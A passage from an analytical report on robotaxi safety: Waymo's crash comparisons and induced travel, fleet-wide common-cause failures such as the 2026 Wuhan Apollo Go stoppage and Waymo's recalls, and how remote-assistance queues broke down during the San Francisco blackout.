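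Waymo replied that its empty share is falling as it uses its fleet more efficiently. The company owns its cars, so it loses money on every empty mile. It also pointed out that it had about 3,500 vehicles nationwide, against more than 100,000 for-hire drivers in New York alone, and that New York would not replace its whole taxi fleet with Waymos. These are fair points about the present, although Abdelhalim's figures show that most of the improvement came before mid-2025. They also don't concern induced travel. The mileage reports show whether a car had a passenger, but not whether that passenger would otherwise have driven, taken a bus or stayed at home.

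### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the largest comparison of robotaxis with human drivers. The latest version covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
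| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo counts its own crashes, whoever was at fault, from the reports that federal rules require. It calculates the human crash rate from police records and mileage in the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because the federal safety agency estimates that people don't report about 32% of them to the police.

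The size of the improvement depends a good deal on how Waymo calculates the human benchmark. For injury crashes, the benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's own rates are close together, at 0.67 and 0.56. But Waymo's rate is still lower when the benchmark is calculated less favourably. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would be 74% lower. In Los Angeles, the city with the smallest improvement, the reduction is 65%. Rear-end collisions fell less than most types, by 48%.

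A second objection is that the average human-driven car is old and its driver is sometimes drunk. Waymo has no good mileage figures for sober drivers, but its study with the insurer Swiss Re compared 25 million of its miles with insurance claims for recent car models. Claims for bodily injury were 90% lower. Waymo also says there are no public data good enough for a comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers, who may well be safer than average. And an empty car has no occupant to injure. This can't explain the whole result, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag fell just as much.

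Outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation. The Streetsblog SF opinion article *U.S. Should Scale Autonomous Vehicles Thoughtfully, Not Slam the Brakes* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found 81% fewer injury crashes. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all of Waymo, calls for more independent studies. As of December 2025, they knew of no other developer that had released enough data for a rigorous assessment.

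Sam Schwartz, whose programme produced the Hunter College report, compared Waymo to a rookie baseball player who claims a great batting average after one game. Americans drove almost 20 trillion miles while Waymo drove 200 million. Waymo replies that the precision of the comparison depends on how many crashes its own fleet would be expected to have, and hardly at all on how far everyone else drives. Waymo is right about injuries, since its cars would have had about 1,023 injury crashes at the human rate but had about 182, a difference too large to plausibly be luck.

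Schwartz has a point about deaths. Scanlon and colleagues give the national rate for 2024 as 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's mileage would result in about three deaths. With so few expected, a difference from the national rate is very hard to detect, and Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths.

### How much extra driving would cancel the gain

Suppose automation changes an activity's harm rate from r to r′ and its mileage from E to E′, while severity stays the same. Harm from that activity then rises only if:

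E′ ÷ E > r ÷ r′

Total injuries rise only if driving grows by a larger factor than the old injury rate per mile divided by the new one. If the new rate is one fifth of the old, mileage must grow more than fivefold before injuries exceed their old level. If the new rate is only 10% lower, an increase of just over 11% is enough.

For Waymo's injury crashes the ratio is 3.77 ÷ 0.67, or about 5.6, so mileage would have to rise by about 460% to cause a net increase in crashes. Waymo understates this figure, to its own disadvantage, when it answers the worry about extra driving. It says that mileage would have to rise by over 80%, because its cars prevent more than 80% of crashes.

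The rule also works in reverse, to show how much safer a vehicle must be to make up for a given growth in driving.

| Estimate | Growth in vehicle miles | Fall in the injury rate needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Naz and Mattingly, average | 6% | 6% |
| Taiebat and colleagues, highest | 47% | 32% |
| Sacramento experiment | 60% | 38% |
| Bay Area pilot, central estimate | 83% | 45% |
| Bay Area pilot, highest figure | 341% | 77% |

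Waymo's 82% is enough in every row. A car that was only 10% safer than a human driver would pass the usual test of positive risk balance, but would be enough only in the first row. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that found that launching vehicles only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. In that study's model, the benefit in the early years is small enough that a modest amount of induced travel would remove it.

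### What happened with ride-hailing

Uber and Lyft made car travel easier without replacing the human driver, so the crash rate per mile probably stayed about the same. Almost any extra driving should therefore have led to extra crashes.

Barrios, Hochberg and Yi (2023), in *The Cost of Convenience*, looked for this effect in American cities. Because ride-hailing reached cities at different times, they could compare those that already had it with those that did not. An earlier version of the paper estimated that traffic deaths rose by 2–3%, with increases among both pedestrians and vehicle occupants. Driving on main roads, fuel use, hours of delay and new car registrations also rose. The effects were larger in cities where many people had used public transport or shared cars, which fits the idea that passengers were switching to ride-hailing. Barrios and colleagues estimate the annual cost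 in lives at $5.33 billion to $13.24 billion.

City Observatory's *Unsafe Uber?* criticised a 2018 draft of the study and remained sceptical after the revision. A comparison of cities over time can allow for nationwide changes, such as a fall in petrol prices, but it is less good at allowing for local ones, and the companies chose where to launch first. If they preferred fast-growing cities, where traffic was getting worse anyway, the study would wrongly attribute some of the effects of that growth to ride-hailing. An effect of 2–3% is small enough for this to matter. The rise in driving and delay seems more secure than the exact number of deaths, because several measures of it moved together.

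The study is relevant to robotaxis mostly because it shows that a convenient taxi service can put more cars on the road. Its death toll does not carry over to robotaxis, because Uber's arrival did not cut the injury rate by four fifths.

### Counting only miles with a passenger

Crash rates per vehicle mile favour robotaxis, because a robotaxi drives nearly two miles to carry a passenger one mile, while a private car always carries someone making a trip. Dividing injury crashes by occupied miles gives a fairer comparison. The calculation below uses Waymo's crash rate for all its cities and assumes that the share of its miles that are occupied is the same everywhere as in California. It also assumes that human ride-hailing drivers crash as often as other drivers and have a passenger for 60% of their miles.

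| Vehicle | Injury crashes per million vehicle miles | Share of miles with a passenger | Injury crashes per million occupied miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxi | 0.67 | 53.6% | 1.25 |
| Private car | 3.77 | 100% | 3.77 |
| Human ride-hailing | 3.77 (assumed) | 60% (assumed) | 6.28 |

Against a private car, the robotaxi's advantage shrinks from a factor of 5.6 to 3, so injuries would return to their old level if occupied travel tripled, rather than grew more than fivefold. Human ride-hailing is probably the more relevant comparison for many robotaxi trips. There the factor is about 5, because those drivers also spend a lot of time looking for passengers. If ride-hailing drivers crash only half as often as the average driver, the factor falls to 2.5, which still leaves the robotaxi well ahead.

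The result reverses when passengers switch from buses, and injury crashes increase. There is no good local bus rate to compare with Waymo's figures, so this estimate uses the invented city's rate of 0.1 injury crashes per million passenger-miles and assumes one passenger per robotaxi. Moving a million passenger-miles from buses to robotaxis then adds about 1.15 injury crashes. If the buses keep running half-empty, the shift adds the full 1.25 because they are still exposed to the same traffic.

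Moving a million miles from private cars to robotaxis, by contrast, prevents about 2.5 injuries, so total injuries rise only if about two thirds or more of the robotaxis' passengers would otherwise have taken the bus. The invented city had more injury crashes after automation because its robotaxis were only twice as safe as its taxi drivers. If they had matched Waymo's ratio of 5.6, injury crashes would have fallen from 19 to about 8, even with 10 million miles moved from buses to robotaxis.

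### Congestion, emissions and bus fares

The same rule gives much worse results for some other harms. A robotaxi takes up about as much road as any other car, so for congestion the ratio of the old rate to the new one is close to one, and nearly every extra mile adds to congestion unless automated cars use the road more efficiently. Mattingly considers even a 6% increase enough to jam key intersections, according to Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2026). The Hunter College researchers calculated that 2,000 robotaxis in New York would add 293,800 vehicle miles a day if they replaced no existing taxi trips. That would not bring the city to a halt, but some of those miles would be driven empty and benefit no passenger.

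Emissions depend on what powers the car. Taiebat and colleagues found that a 20% improvement in fuel economy would save no energy if the cost of travel time fell by 38%, which is well within the range other researchers expect. Assuming a 15% improvement, they estimated that American fuel use could fall by as much as 10.56 billion gallons a year or rise by as much as 15.26 billion. Electric cars emit less per mile, so they can be driven more before total emissions rise, but they cause just as much congestion.

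Public transport has even less protection, because it loses a fare whenever a passenger switches to a robotaxi, however safe the robotaxi is. The large drop in transit use in Sacramento came from 43 households with a private chauffeur, so it doesn't show that robotaxis are drawing passengers away from buses anywhere. Harb and colleagues nonetheless suggest discouraging empty trips before private driverless cars become common, with exceptions for older, disabled and poorer people.

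Induced travel can reverse improvements in congestion, emissions or transit finances at levels of growth that researchers consider likely. It could reverse a reduction in injuries if the vehicles were only slightly safer than human drivers, if most of their passengers came from buses, or if driving multiplied several times. At Waymo's measured injury rate, none of the forecast increases in driving would come close to reversing it. The same is probably true of deaths, given how few serious injuries there have been, but how the vehicles' death rate compares with that of human drivers is still unknown.

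## When one fault stops a whole fleet

Most events in Waymo's crash record involved only one of its cars, so the record gives little information about faults that could stop hundreds of cars together. The invented company with 300 robotaxis left such faults out of its safety case by assuming, in writing, that faults affect one vehicle at a time.

Failures among human taxi drivers are nearly independent. A driver who falls ill takes only one taxi off the road. Robotaxis in one fleet usually run the same software and depend on the same maps, servers, mobile network and remote staff. A fault in any of these can stop many vehicles at once, which is called a common-cause failure. The danger grows with fleet concentration, when many vehicles share one operator, software version or control centre. A city with three robotaxi companies is less concentrated than a city with one, unless all three rent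 the same servers.

### How correlation changes the odds

Suppose a fleet has N vehicles, and at any moment each has a probability p of being out of action. The average number out of action is Np. The variance, which measures how widely the number swings around that average, is:

Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

ρ (rho) is the correlation between the failures of any two vehicles. When ρ = 0, one vehicle's failure doesn't change the chance that another will fail, and when ρ = 1, they all fail together or not at all. The term Np(1 − p) is the variance when failures are independent. The square bracket accounts for pairs that tend to fail together, and includes N − 1 because each vehicle forms a pair with N − 1 others. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is easier to interpret because it is a number of vehicles.

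With 1,000 vehicles and p = 0.001, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Average number failed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 31.6 |

A correlation of 0.1 would hardly matter in a fleet of two, where the bracket would be 1.1. In a fleet of 1,000, the bracket is 1 + 999 × 0.1, or about 101, so the standard deviation is about ten times what it would be if failures were independent.

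A fairly ordinary fault could produce that correlation. Suppose a shared server stops the whole fleet for one ten-thousandth of the time, about 53 minutes a year, and all other failures are independent. If each car is out of action for just under nine hours a year in total, the server causes only a tenth of its downtime. An engineer studying one car's log would probably worry more about the other nine tenths. Yet the chance of finding ten or more cars out of action at a given moment is about 1 in 10,000, compared with about 1 in 9 million if all failures were independent.

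Correlation raises expected harm when harm grows faster than the number of stopped cars. If harm were simply proportional to that number, expected harm would depend only on the average, which is the same in every row of the table. If harm grew with the square of the number, expected harm would be proportional to the variance plus the square of the average. That sum is about 2 for independent failures and 102 at ρ = 0.1, or roughly 50 times as much harm for the same average. The square is only an illustration, but on busy roads harm probably does grow faster than the number of stopped cars, because one stopped car can trap others and block the way for whoever comes to remove them.

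### Where a car should stop

An automated vehicle that cannot continue its trip should enter a stable state called the minimal risk condition. The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At level 4, the system must reach a minimal risk condition without help. Depending on the fault, the car might drive to a depot, pull onto the shoulder or stop where it is.

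Stopping in the lane can be the safer choice when one car has a fault, but not when a hundred cars do it at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car loses its connection on a ring road. Driving slowly to the next exit has a 10 in a million chance of injuring someone. Stopping in the lane has a 5 in a million chance if no other car has stopped, because the drivers behind have room to go round. So the designer programs the car to stop. But if a hundred cars stop on the same few roads, there is less room to go round, queues build up where drivers don't expect them, and the chance rises to 50 in a million for each car. It would then be safer for every car to head for the exit.

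The car can't detect how many others have stopped, especially when it has just lost its connection. But its designers know that a lost connection often affects many cars at once, so for this fault they should choose a rule that works when the whole fleet follows it.

After a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars standing in intersections and traffic lanes, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a stop should have to meet a minimum standard to count as a minimal risk condition. He would classify a vehicle as level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote assistance. If it just pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is "arguably" the better classification. On this view, a company could not satisfy the level 4 requirement simply by making its cars stop.

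Stopping may be the best option for a car that has lost its brakes or most of its sensors, and a person whose engine dies also stops in the lane. Smith's test allows for this because it compares the car's behaviour with what a human driver would have done. The cars that fail it would mainly be those that can still detect their surroundings and steer but have been programmed to wait for advice. Smith also noticed that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult when the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent.

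### The Wuhan stoppage

The Chinese technology company Baidu runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, and Wuhan is one of the service's main cities. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many Apollo Go cars there stopped in the road.

Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Early the next morning, they said that nobody was hurt and that they suspected a system failure. Cheng (2026), in *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan*, adds that police said all passengers had got out of the cars safely and the exact cause was still under investigation.

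The official accounts referred to "several" or "numerous" cars. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) attributes the usual figure of at least 100 to a traffic officer in a video published by the news outlet The Paper. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a July article on a Chinese news portal, puts the number at 80 to 100, on the Second and Third Ring Roads and other main routes.

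Passengers had very different experiences. Lu Guanggu told Wang (2026) that his car stopped on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road and that his 20-minute trip took nearly two hours (*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the traffic. A video he supplied shows the car's phone system repeatedly cutting off his calls for help (City News Service, *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*). Another passenger got through within seconds of pressing the SOS button and got out of the car, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

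Press reports also describe collisions, which the police announcement apparently left out. Wang mentions online videos of Apollo Go cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. In ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026), the driver of an off-road vehicle reports hitting a stopped robotaxi on another elevated road, badly damaging the front of the vehicle. The authorities later held both sides partly liable. These reports show that the stopped cars endangered other traffic. They are still consistent with what the police said about injuries, since a crash can damage a vehicle without hurting anyone.

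The most common explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers. 凤凰网 presents this as fact and adds that the loss of contact triggered a minimal-risk routine that stopped the cars where they were, but it names no source. An automated message in Lu's car also gave a "network issue" as the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communications breakdown was more likely than a failure of the driving software. He inferred this from so many cars having stopped together.

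Loss of contact with the cloud remains the most likely explanation, but Baidu has apparently never confirmed it. Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish its findings, but FintecDaily reported that, as of 5 September, Baidu had disclosed neither the cause nor what it had changed. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026), a detailed article of 27 November about Apollo Go's business in the city, describes months of corrective work but gives no cause.

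Accounts of when service stopped also differed. According to early reports, the cars were running again by the morning of 1 April, but Apollo Go's customer service then confirmed that it had suspended rides across the city. In early August people could again hail cars in three outlying districts, though users in one of them waited a long time without getting one. In November local officials were still describing road tests in preparation for a phased commercial return, according to 虎嗅网. Meanwhile Apollo Go had updated its terms of service to list network faults and lost communications among the risks that passengers accept when they order a ride, FintecDaily reports. This may help Baidu in a dispute with a passenger, but it doesn't help the driver behind a stopped robotaxi, who never agreed to the terms.

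Baidu still promotes Apollo Go by comparing it with human drivers. In November its chief executive, Robin Li, called the service about ten times as safe, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately...* (2026). Even if he is right, the comparison can't be used to predict how often the fleet will stop together or for how long. The Wuhan incident shows that around a hundred cars can stop on fast roads on the same evening, which would be practically impossible if cars failed independently at the rate in the table. It doesn't show that robotaxis are more dangerous overall, since none of these accounts reports an injury.

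China was already writing a mandatory safety standard for automated driving. Under the version completed on 16 June 2026, according to 凤凰网, a car whose connection is unstable or whose remote assistance fails must carry out a reasonable manoeuvre using its own systems and may not leave the problem to remote staff. The government has since issued the standard, GB 44721—2026, which is due to take effect on 1 July 2027, the Xinhua journalists 唐 and 周 (2026) reported in *自动驾驶系统安全要求国家标准发布*. Their summary does not mention the rule on lost communications, so the June wording may have changed. If the rule survived, its effect depends largely on what counts as "reasonable", because a regulator that accepts a stop in a fast lane would not have prevented what happened in Wuhan.

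### One defect in every Waymo

A fleet can share a defect without stopping all at once. In June 2026 Waymo recalled all 3,871 of its cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. According to the company's filing with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026), the cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed, because the software failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect.

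The fault appeared only when a car met a certain kind of closure, so the errors came in clusters. On 19 April, five cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, where another car had done the same eight days earlier. On 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. If a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver will probably read it correctly, but a second car with the same software is likely to repeat the first one's mistake. Road workers may therefore have to deal with several cars in one night.

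Waymo restricted freeway driving, began installing new software on 16 June and had updated every affected car by 29 June, but the problem came back. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymos entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and that another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 the next day. California's DMV barred Waymo from driverless freeway operation in an order that took effect on 11 November and became public on 17 November. A DMV spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the "recurring incursions" into construction zones were an imminent hazard to the public and had continued despite earlier corrective action.

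Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions. The company also paused freeway driving in its other markets. It is unclear whether the cars in November failed for the same reason as those in May, and Waymo called the episodes largely isolated. But its record of 82% fewer injury crashes does little to answer the DMV, because that comparison excludes freeways. A good average can also hide the risk to a small group such as road workers.

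### Would different software help?

One remedy is to have several teams write the software independently, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They gave students at two American universities the same specification for a simple missile-defence program, and the students independently wrote 27 versions. Each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs.

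Six of the programs never failed, and most of the others failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Some failures coincided because programmers had made the same error in reasoning. For example, several compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact mathematics but can give the wrong answer with a computer's limited precision. Failures also coincided because certain inputs were hard, and different programmers got them wrong.

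The experiment used students writing versions of a single small program, so its figures don't carry over to robotaxis. But the result undermines any safety case that multiplies the failure rates of two separately written systems as if they were independent. Two robotaxi companies might, for example, both train their software on too few examples of night-time roadworks, and both fleets could then fail there. Using separately written systems still helps, since most of the programs handled most of the difficult inputs correctly, but it helps less than multiplying the failure rates would suggest.

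Competition may also leave less diversity than would be best for everyone. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, which they call algorithmic monoculture. In their model, two firms hire from one pool of applicants, one after the other. Each can rank the applicants with a shared algorithm or with its own human evaluator, who is less accurate but makes independent mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that in some cases each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two would make better hires in total if both used human evaluators. When both use the algorithm, the second firm gets no independent assessment of the remaining applicants.

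This happens even though the algorithm never breaks down and is more accurate than either evaluator. The theorem refutes the general argument that if a tool is better for each user, it must be better for all of them together. It doesn't prove that a city is worse off with one robotaxi supplier, because it concerns hiring, and robotaxis don't compete for a pool of applicants in this way. Automated traders with similar strategies can cause trouble for related reasons. Each city might sensibly choose the robotaxi supplier with the lowest crash rate, and the country could end up with one supplier whose mistakes appear everywhere.

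### One repair for every car

Shared software also has a large advantage, because one repair can fix every car. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. That same day the company restricted where and when all 3,791 of its driverless cars could operate, to keep them away from similar floods, as it reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). If a taxi driver learns to avoid a flooded underpass, the lesson may reach a few colleagues, but no authority could teach it to thousands of human drivers in a day.

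An earlier recall shows how software updates can both spread a fault through a fleet and quickly remove it. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses. A software release of August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users would do, and some cars then wrongly concluded that they were blocking a stopped school bus and drove on while its lights were still flashing. Most of the fleet received this release in mid-September, and for about seven weeks children were getting off buses near cars with the fault. Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

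Whether sharing software is good on balance depends mostly on how the harm arrives. Suppose a fault in the hypothetical fleet of 300 cars causes one dangerous event per 1,000 car-days, or about one every three days. If the company notices after the third event, around day ten, and updates the cars steadily over the next 12 days, there will be about five events. Three hundred human drivers with the same bad habit, whom nobody could correct, would cause about 110 in a year. Shared software is clearly better here, provided that the company is watching and the repair works. The construction-zone recall is a warning that the repair may not work.

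When a server failure stops all 300 cars in the same minute, most of the harm is done before the company can learn from the first few stoppages. The repair may also depend on the system that failed, since a car that has lost contact with the cloud cannot download an update from it. The company therefore has to prepare for this kind of fault in advance, for instance by giving each car a second network connection and the ability to leave the road without outside advice.

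Companies usually limit the damage from shared faults by installing new software in stages, which keeps some of the benefit of shared repairs. If 15 of the 300 cars get the new software first, a fault that stops cars within an hour will affect only those 15. Staging is much less useful against rare faults. A fault that occurs once per 1,000 car-days would take 67 days on average to appear among 15 cars. Staging also slows urgent repairs, so a company needs a faster procedure for those, which could itself spread a new mistake.

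Dividing the fleet among ten independent control centres would make most outages smaller. If each centre failed as often as the single one did, the company would have about ten times as many outages, but each would usually stop 30 cars instead of 300, so the average number of stopped cars would stay the same. If the cars could not restart and the city's tow crews could clear ten a day, clearing the roads after a typical outage would take three days rather than thirty.

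## When help is needed everywhere at once

A stopped robotaxi may need a tow crew or other services. A component safety case can show that this help works for one car on an ordinary day. But a power cut or a storm may leave many cars needing help at once, while the people who would provide it are busy elsewhere.

### What a driverless fleet relies on

A taxi driver can usually deal with a broken traffic light or a flat tyre alone, but a robotaxi company has to provide that ability some other way. *Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems* (Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues, 2024) models a typical fleet as three parts: the vehicles, an operations centre that oversees them, and a maintenance centre that inspects and repairs them. It identifies 20 general ways in which faults, human errors or unsafe interactions among the three could cause harm, and stresses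 the importance of the communication link between the cars and the remote staff.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes how a car sends a specific question to a remote assistance agent, who answers with advice that the car's software can accept or reject. The agents do not watch the cars continuously. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. About half of the agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Only a US team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

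One agent for every 43 cars may well be enough on a normal day. The fleet was giving over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each agent on duty. If one ride in five needed a minute of help, each agent would be busy for about seven minutes an hour. The true figure is not public, because Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

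The questions and answers travel over mobile networks. Several companies told Markey's staff that a car which cannot reach an agent in time will typically pull over and wait, but the Wuhan stoppage showed that a car may stop in a fast lane instead. The cars also need electricity and depots to charge in. If a car cannot move at all, a retrieval crew has to reach it by road, and if the crew is slow, police officers or firefighters may end up moving it. Most of these services depend on the same power grid and streets, so one event can impair several of them.

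### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation belonging to the utility PG&E cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went out across the area, and Waymo's cars stopped in junctions and traffic lanes. The company at first refused to say how many had stalled, or when. Its representative told state regulators on 9 January that the numbers were trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later the company changed its mind, and in a filing of 30 January Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission this account:

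| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | Waymo detects the first dark traffic lights. Its cars go on carrying passengers without notable problems. |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins to recall cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to confirm that it is safe to cross a dark junction rise well above the usual level. Answers take longer, and some cars wait at junctions. |
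| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up the work of parking cars or recalling them. |
| 11 p.m. | The period that Waymo's figures cover ends. |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out. |

The fleet coped for about five hours. Requests then surged, and Waymo had to suspend the service within an hour. The filing does not explain why the surge did not come sooner.

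Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos spent at least some time driving in the affected area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", about two per car. The commission uses this term when a car stands for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and Waymo says the rest ended with manual retrieval.

Waymo argues that the total overstates its effect on traffic, because some cars were waiting behind another stationary vehicle or trying to merge into a queue, and some of those that crews retrieved had already parked out of the way. The company also says it can't always tell whether a car needed help without reviewing each stop. These cautions are reasonable, but the 96% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because two-minute and two-hour stops count the same. The commission had asked how long the stoppages lasted, and Waymo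 gave no durations in its answer.

### Ambulances and fire engines

The county transportation authority, SFCTA, gave a different account of that day after a city hearing on 2 March 2026. It reported that at least three Waymos had got in the way of emergency crews. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and robotaxis obstructed fire crews on two calls, including the one to the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City staff also had trouble reaching Waymo, which took almost an hour to respond in one case. Waymo apologised at the hearing and explained that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers on the hotline that first responders call to get cars moved.

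SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, but only 829 were in the area, so this is almost certainly a misreading of the 1,593 stops. The two accounts agree much better on retrievals. SFCTA counts at least 63, which is just under 4% of 1,593, and both accounts include two cars that first responders moved themselves.

City officials have their own interest in this, because they want Waymo to stop relying on firefighters and police to clear its cars. Waymo accepts that it should stop. The officials are still better placed than Waymo to know what held up an ambulance, and Waymo told the commission that it could not speculate about the experience of first responders.

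SFCTA does not report whether any of the delays harmed someone. Any such harm, such as a patient getting worse while their ambulance is stuck behind a robotaxi, would be missing from Waymo's comparison with human drivers, which counts crashes. It is also unclear how much of the day's gridlock Waymo caused. Police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions, the city advised residents to stay at home, and human drivers were stuck too.

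### How a queue gets out of hand

A small model shows how help that is adequate all afternoon can fail within an hour. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a company runs several thousand robotaxis and its remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. Normally 10 a minute arrive and hardly any car has to wait. Then the lights go out, and 30 a minute arrive. After t minutes:

Requests waiting = (30 − 20) × t

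Wait for the newest request = requests waiting ÷ 20

After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting and the newest will wait 15 minutes, even though the staff are answering as fast as before. If requests then drop back to 10 a minute, the queue shrinks by 10 a minute and takes another half hour to clear.

This leaves out the effect of the waiting cars on each other. A robotaxi standing at a junction holds up the traffic behind it, including other robotaxis, and some of those will ask for help in turn. Suppose every 100 waiting cars cause five extra requests a minute. With Q cars waiting, the queue now grows each minute by:

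Growth = 10 + 0.05 × Q

| Minutes since the lights went out | Waiting, without feedback | Waiting, with feedback | Wait for the newest request, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 130 | 6 minutes |
| 20 | 200 | 344 | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 300 | 696 | 35 minutes |

With feedback, the queue may keep growing even after the power is restored. Once more than 200 cars are waiting, they cause more than 10 extra requests a minute. Together with the normal 10, that is more than the staff can answer. The queue passes 200 after about 14 minutes, and restoring the traffic lights after that does not stop the growth. Growth would slow eventually, because a car that is already waiting makes no new requests. Until then, the company can stop it only by taking cars off the road or clearing the jam some other way.

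Nobody has published data showing how strong this feedback was on 20 December. Smith speculated that poor triage also lengthened the delays. He has observed that companies in the industry often lack good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. If staff answer requests strictly in order, a car in front of a fire station might wait behind 300 others, many of them doing no harm where they are. Waymo later told the city that it had set up a form of triage for operational problems.

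Hiring more agents is expensive. To answer 30 requests a minute in the example, the company would need 50% more staff, and on a normal day they would be idle two thirds of the time. Asking agents to answer faster risks more mistakes, which can be dangerous. According to Markey's staff, federal investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

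Sharing agents among cities helps, because staff who usually answer cars in Phoenix can help cars in San Francisco during a blackout. But if all 829 cars had asked for help at once, the 70 agents on duty in February would have had about 12 requests each, even if they ignored every other city.

### Sensible for one car, harmful for hundreds

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as the law expects of a human driver. Sometimes a car also asks an agent to confirm that it is safe to cross. This makes sense for a single car, because drivers on the other road may not stop and the agent usually answers promptly, so the check adds some safety with little delay. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had just begun to deploy its cars, and they worked well in smaller outages.

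The rule ignores the delay that each request causes to the others. In the version of the example without feedback, an unnecessary request on a normal day delays hardly anyone. If a car makes the same request in the first minute of the blackout, each of the roughly 900 requests that follow over the next half hour waits three seconds longer. That adds up to 45 minutes of extra waiting, much of it in the middle of junctions.

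The car can't take this into account because only the company knows how long the queue is. The company could tell its cars to ask less often when the queue is long, or to keep out of the area. Engineers testing one car at a dark junction would have found the check harmless however often they repeated the test.

Dropping checks will also lead to more crashes if agents often tell a car to wait because somebody is about to drive through the junction without stopping. If they nearly always tell it to go, letting the car decide will make little difference to safety. Waymo has not published how often agents give each answer, so outsiders can't judge how many of the checks it should drop.

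### What Waymo changed

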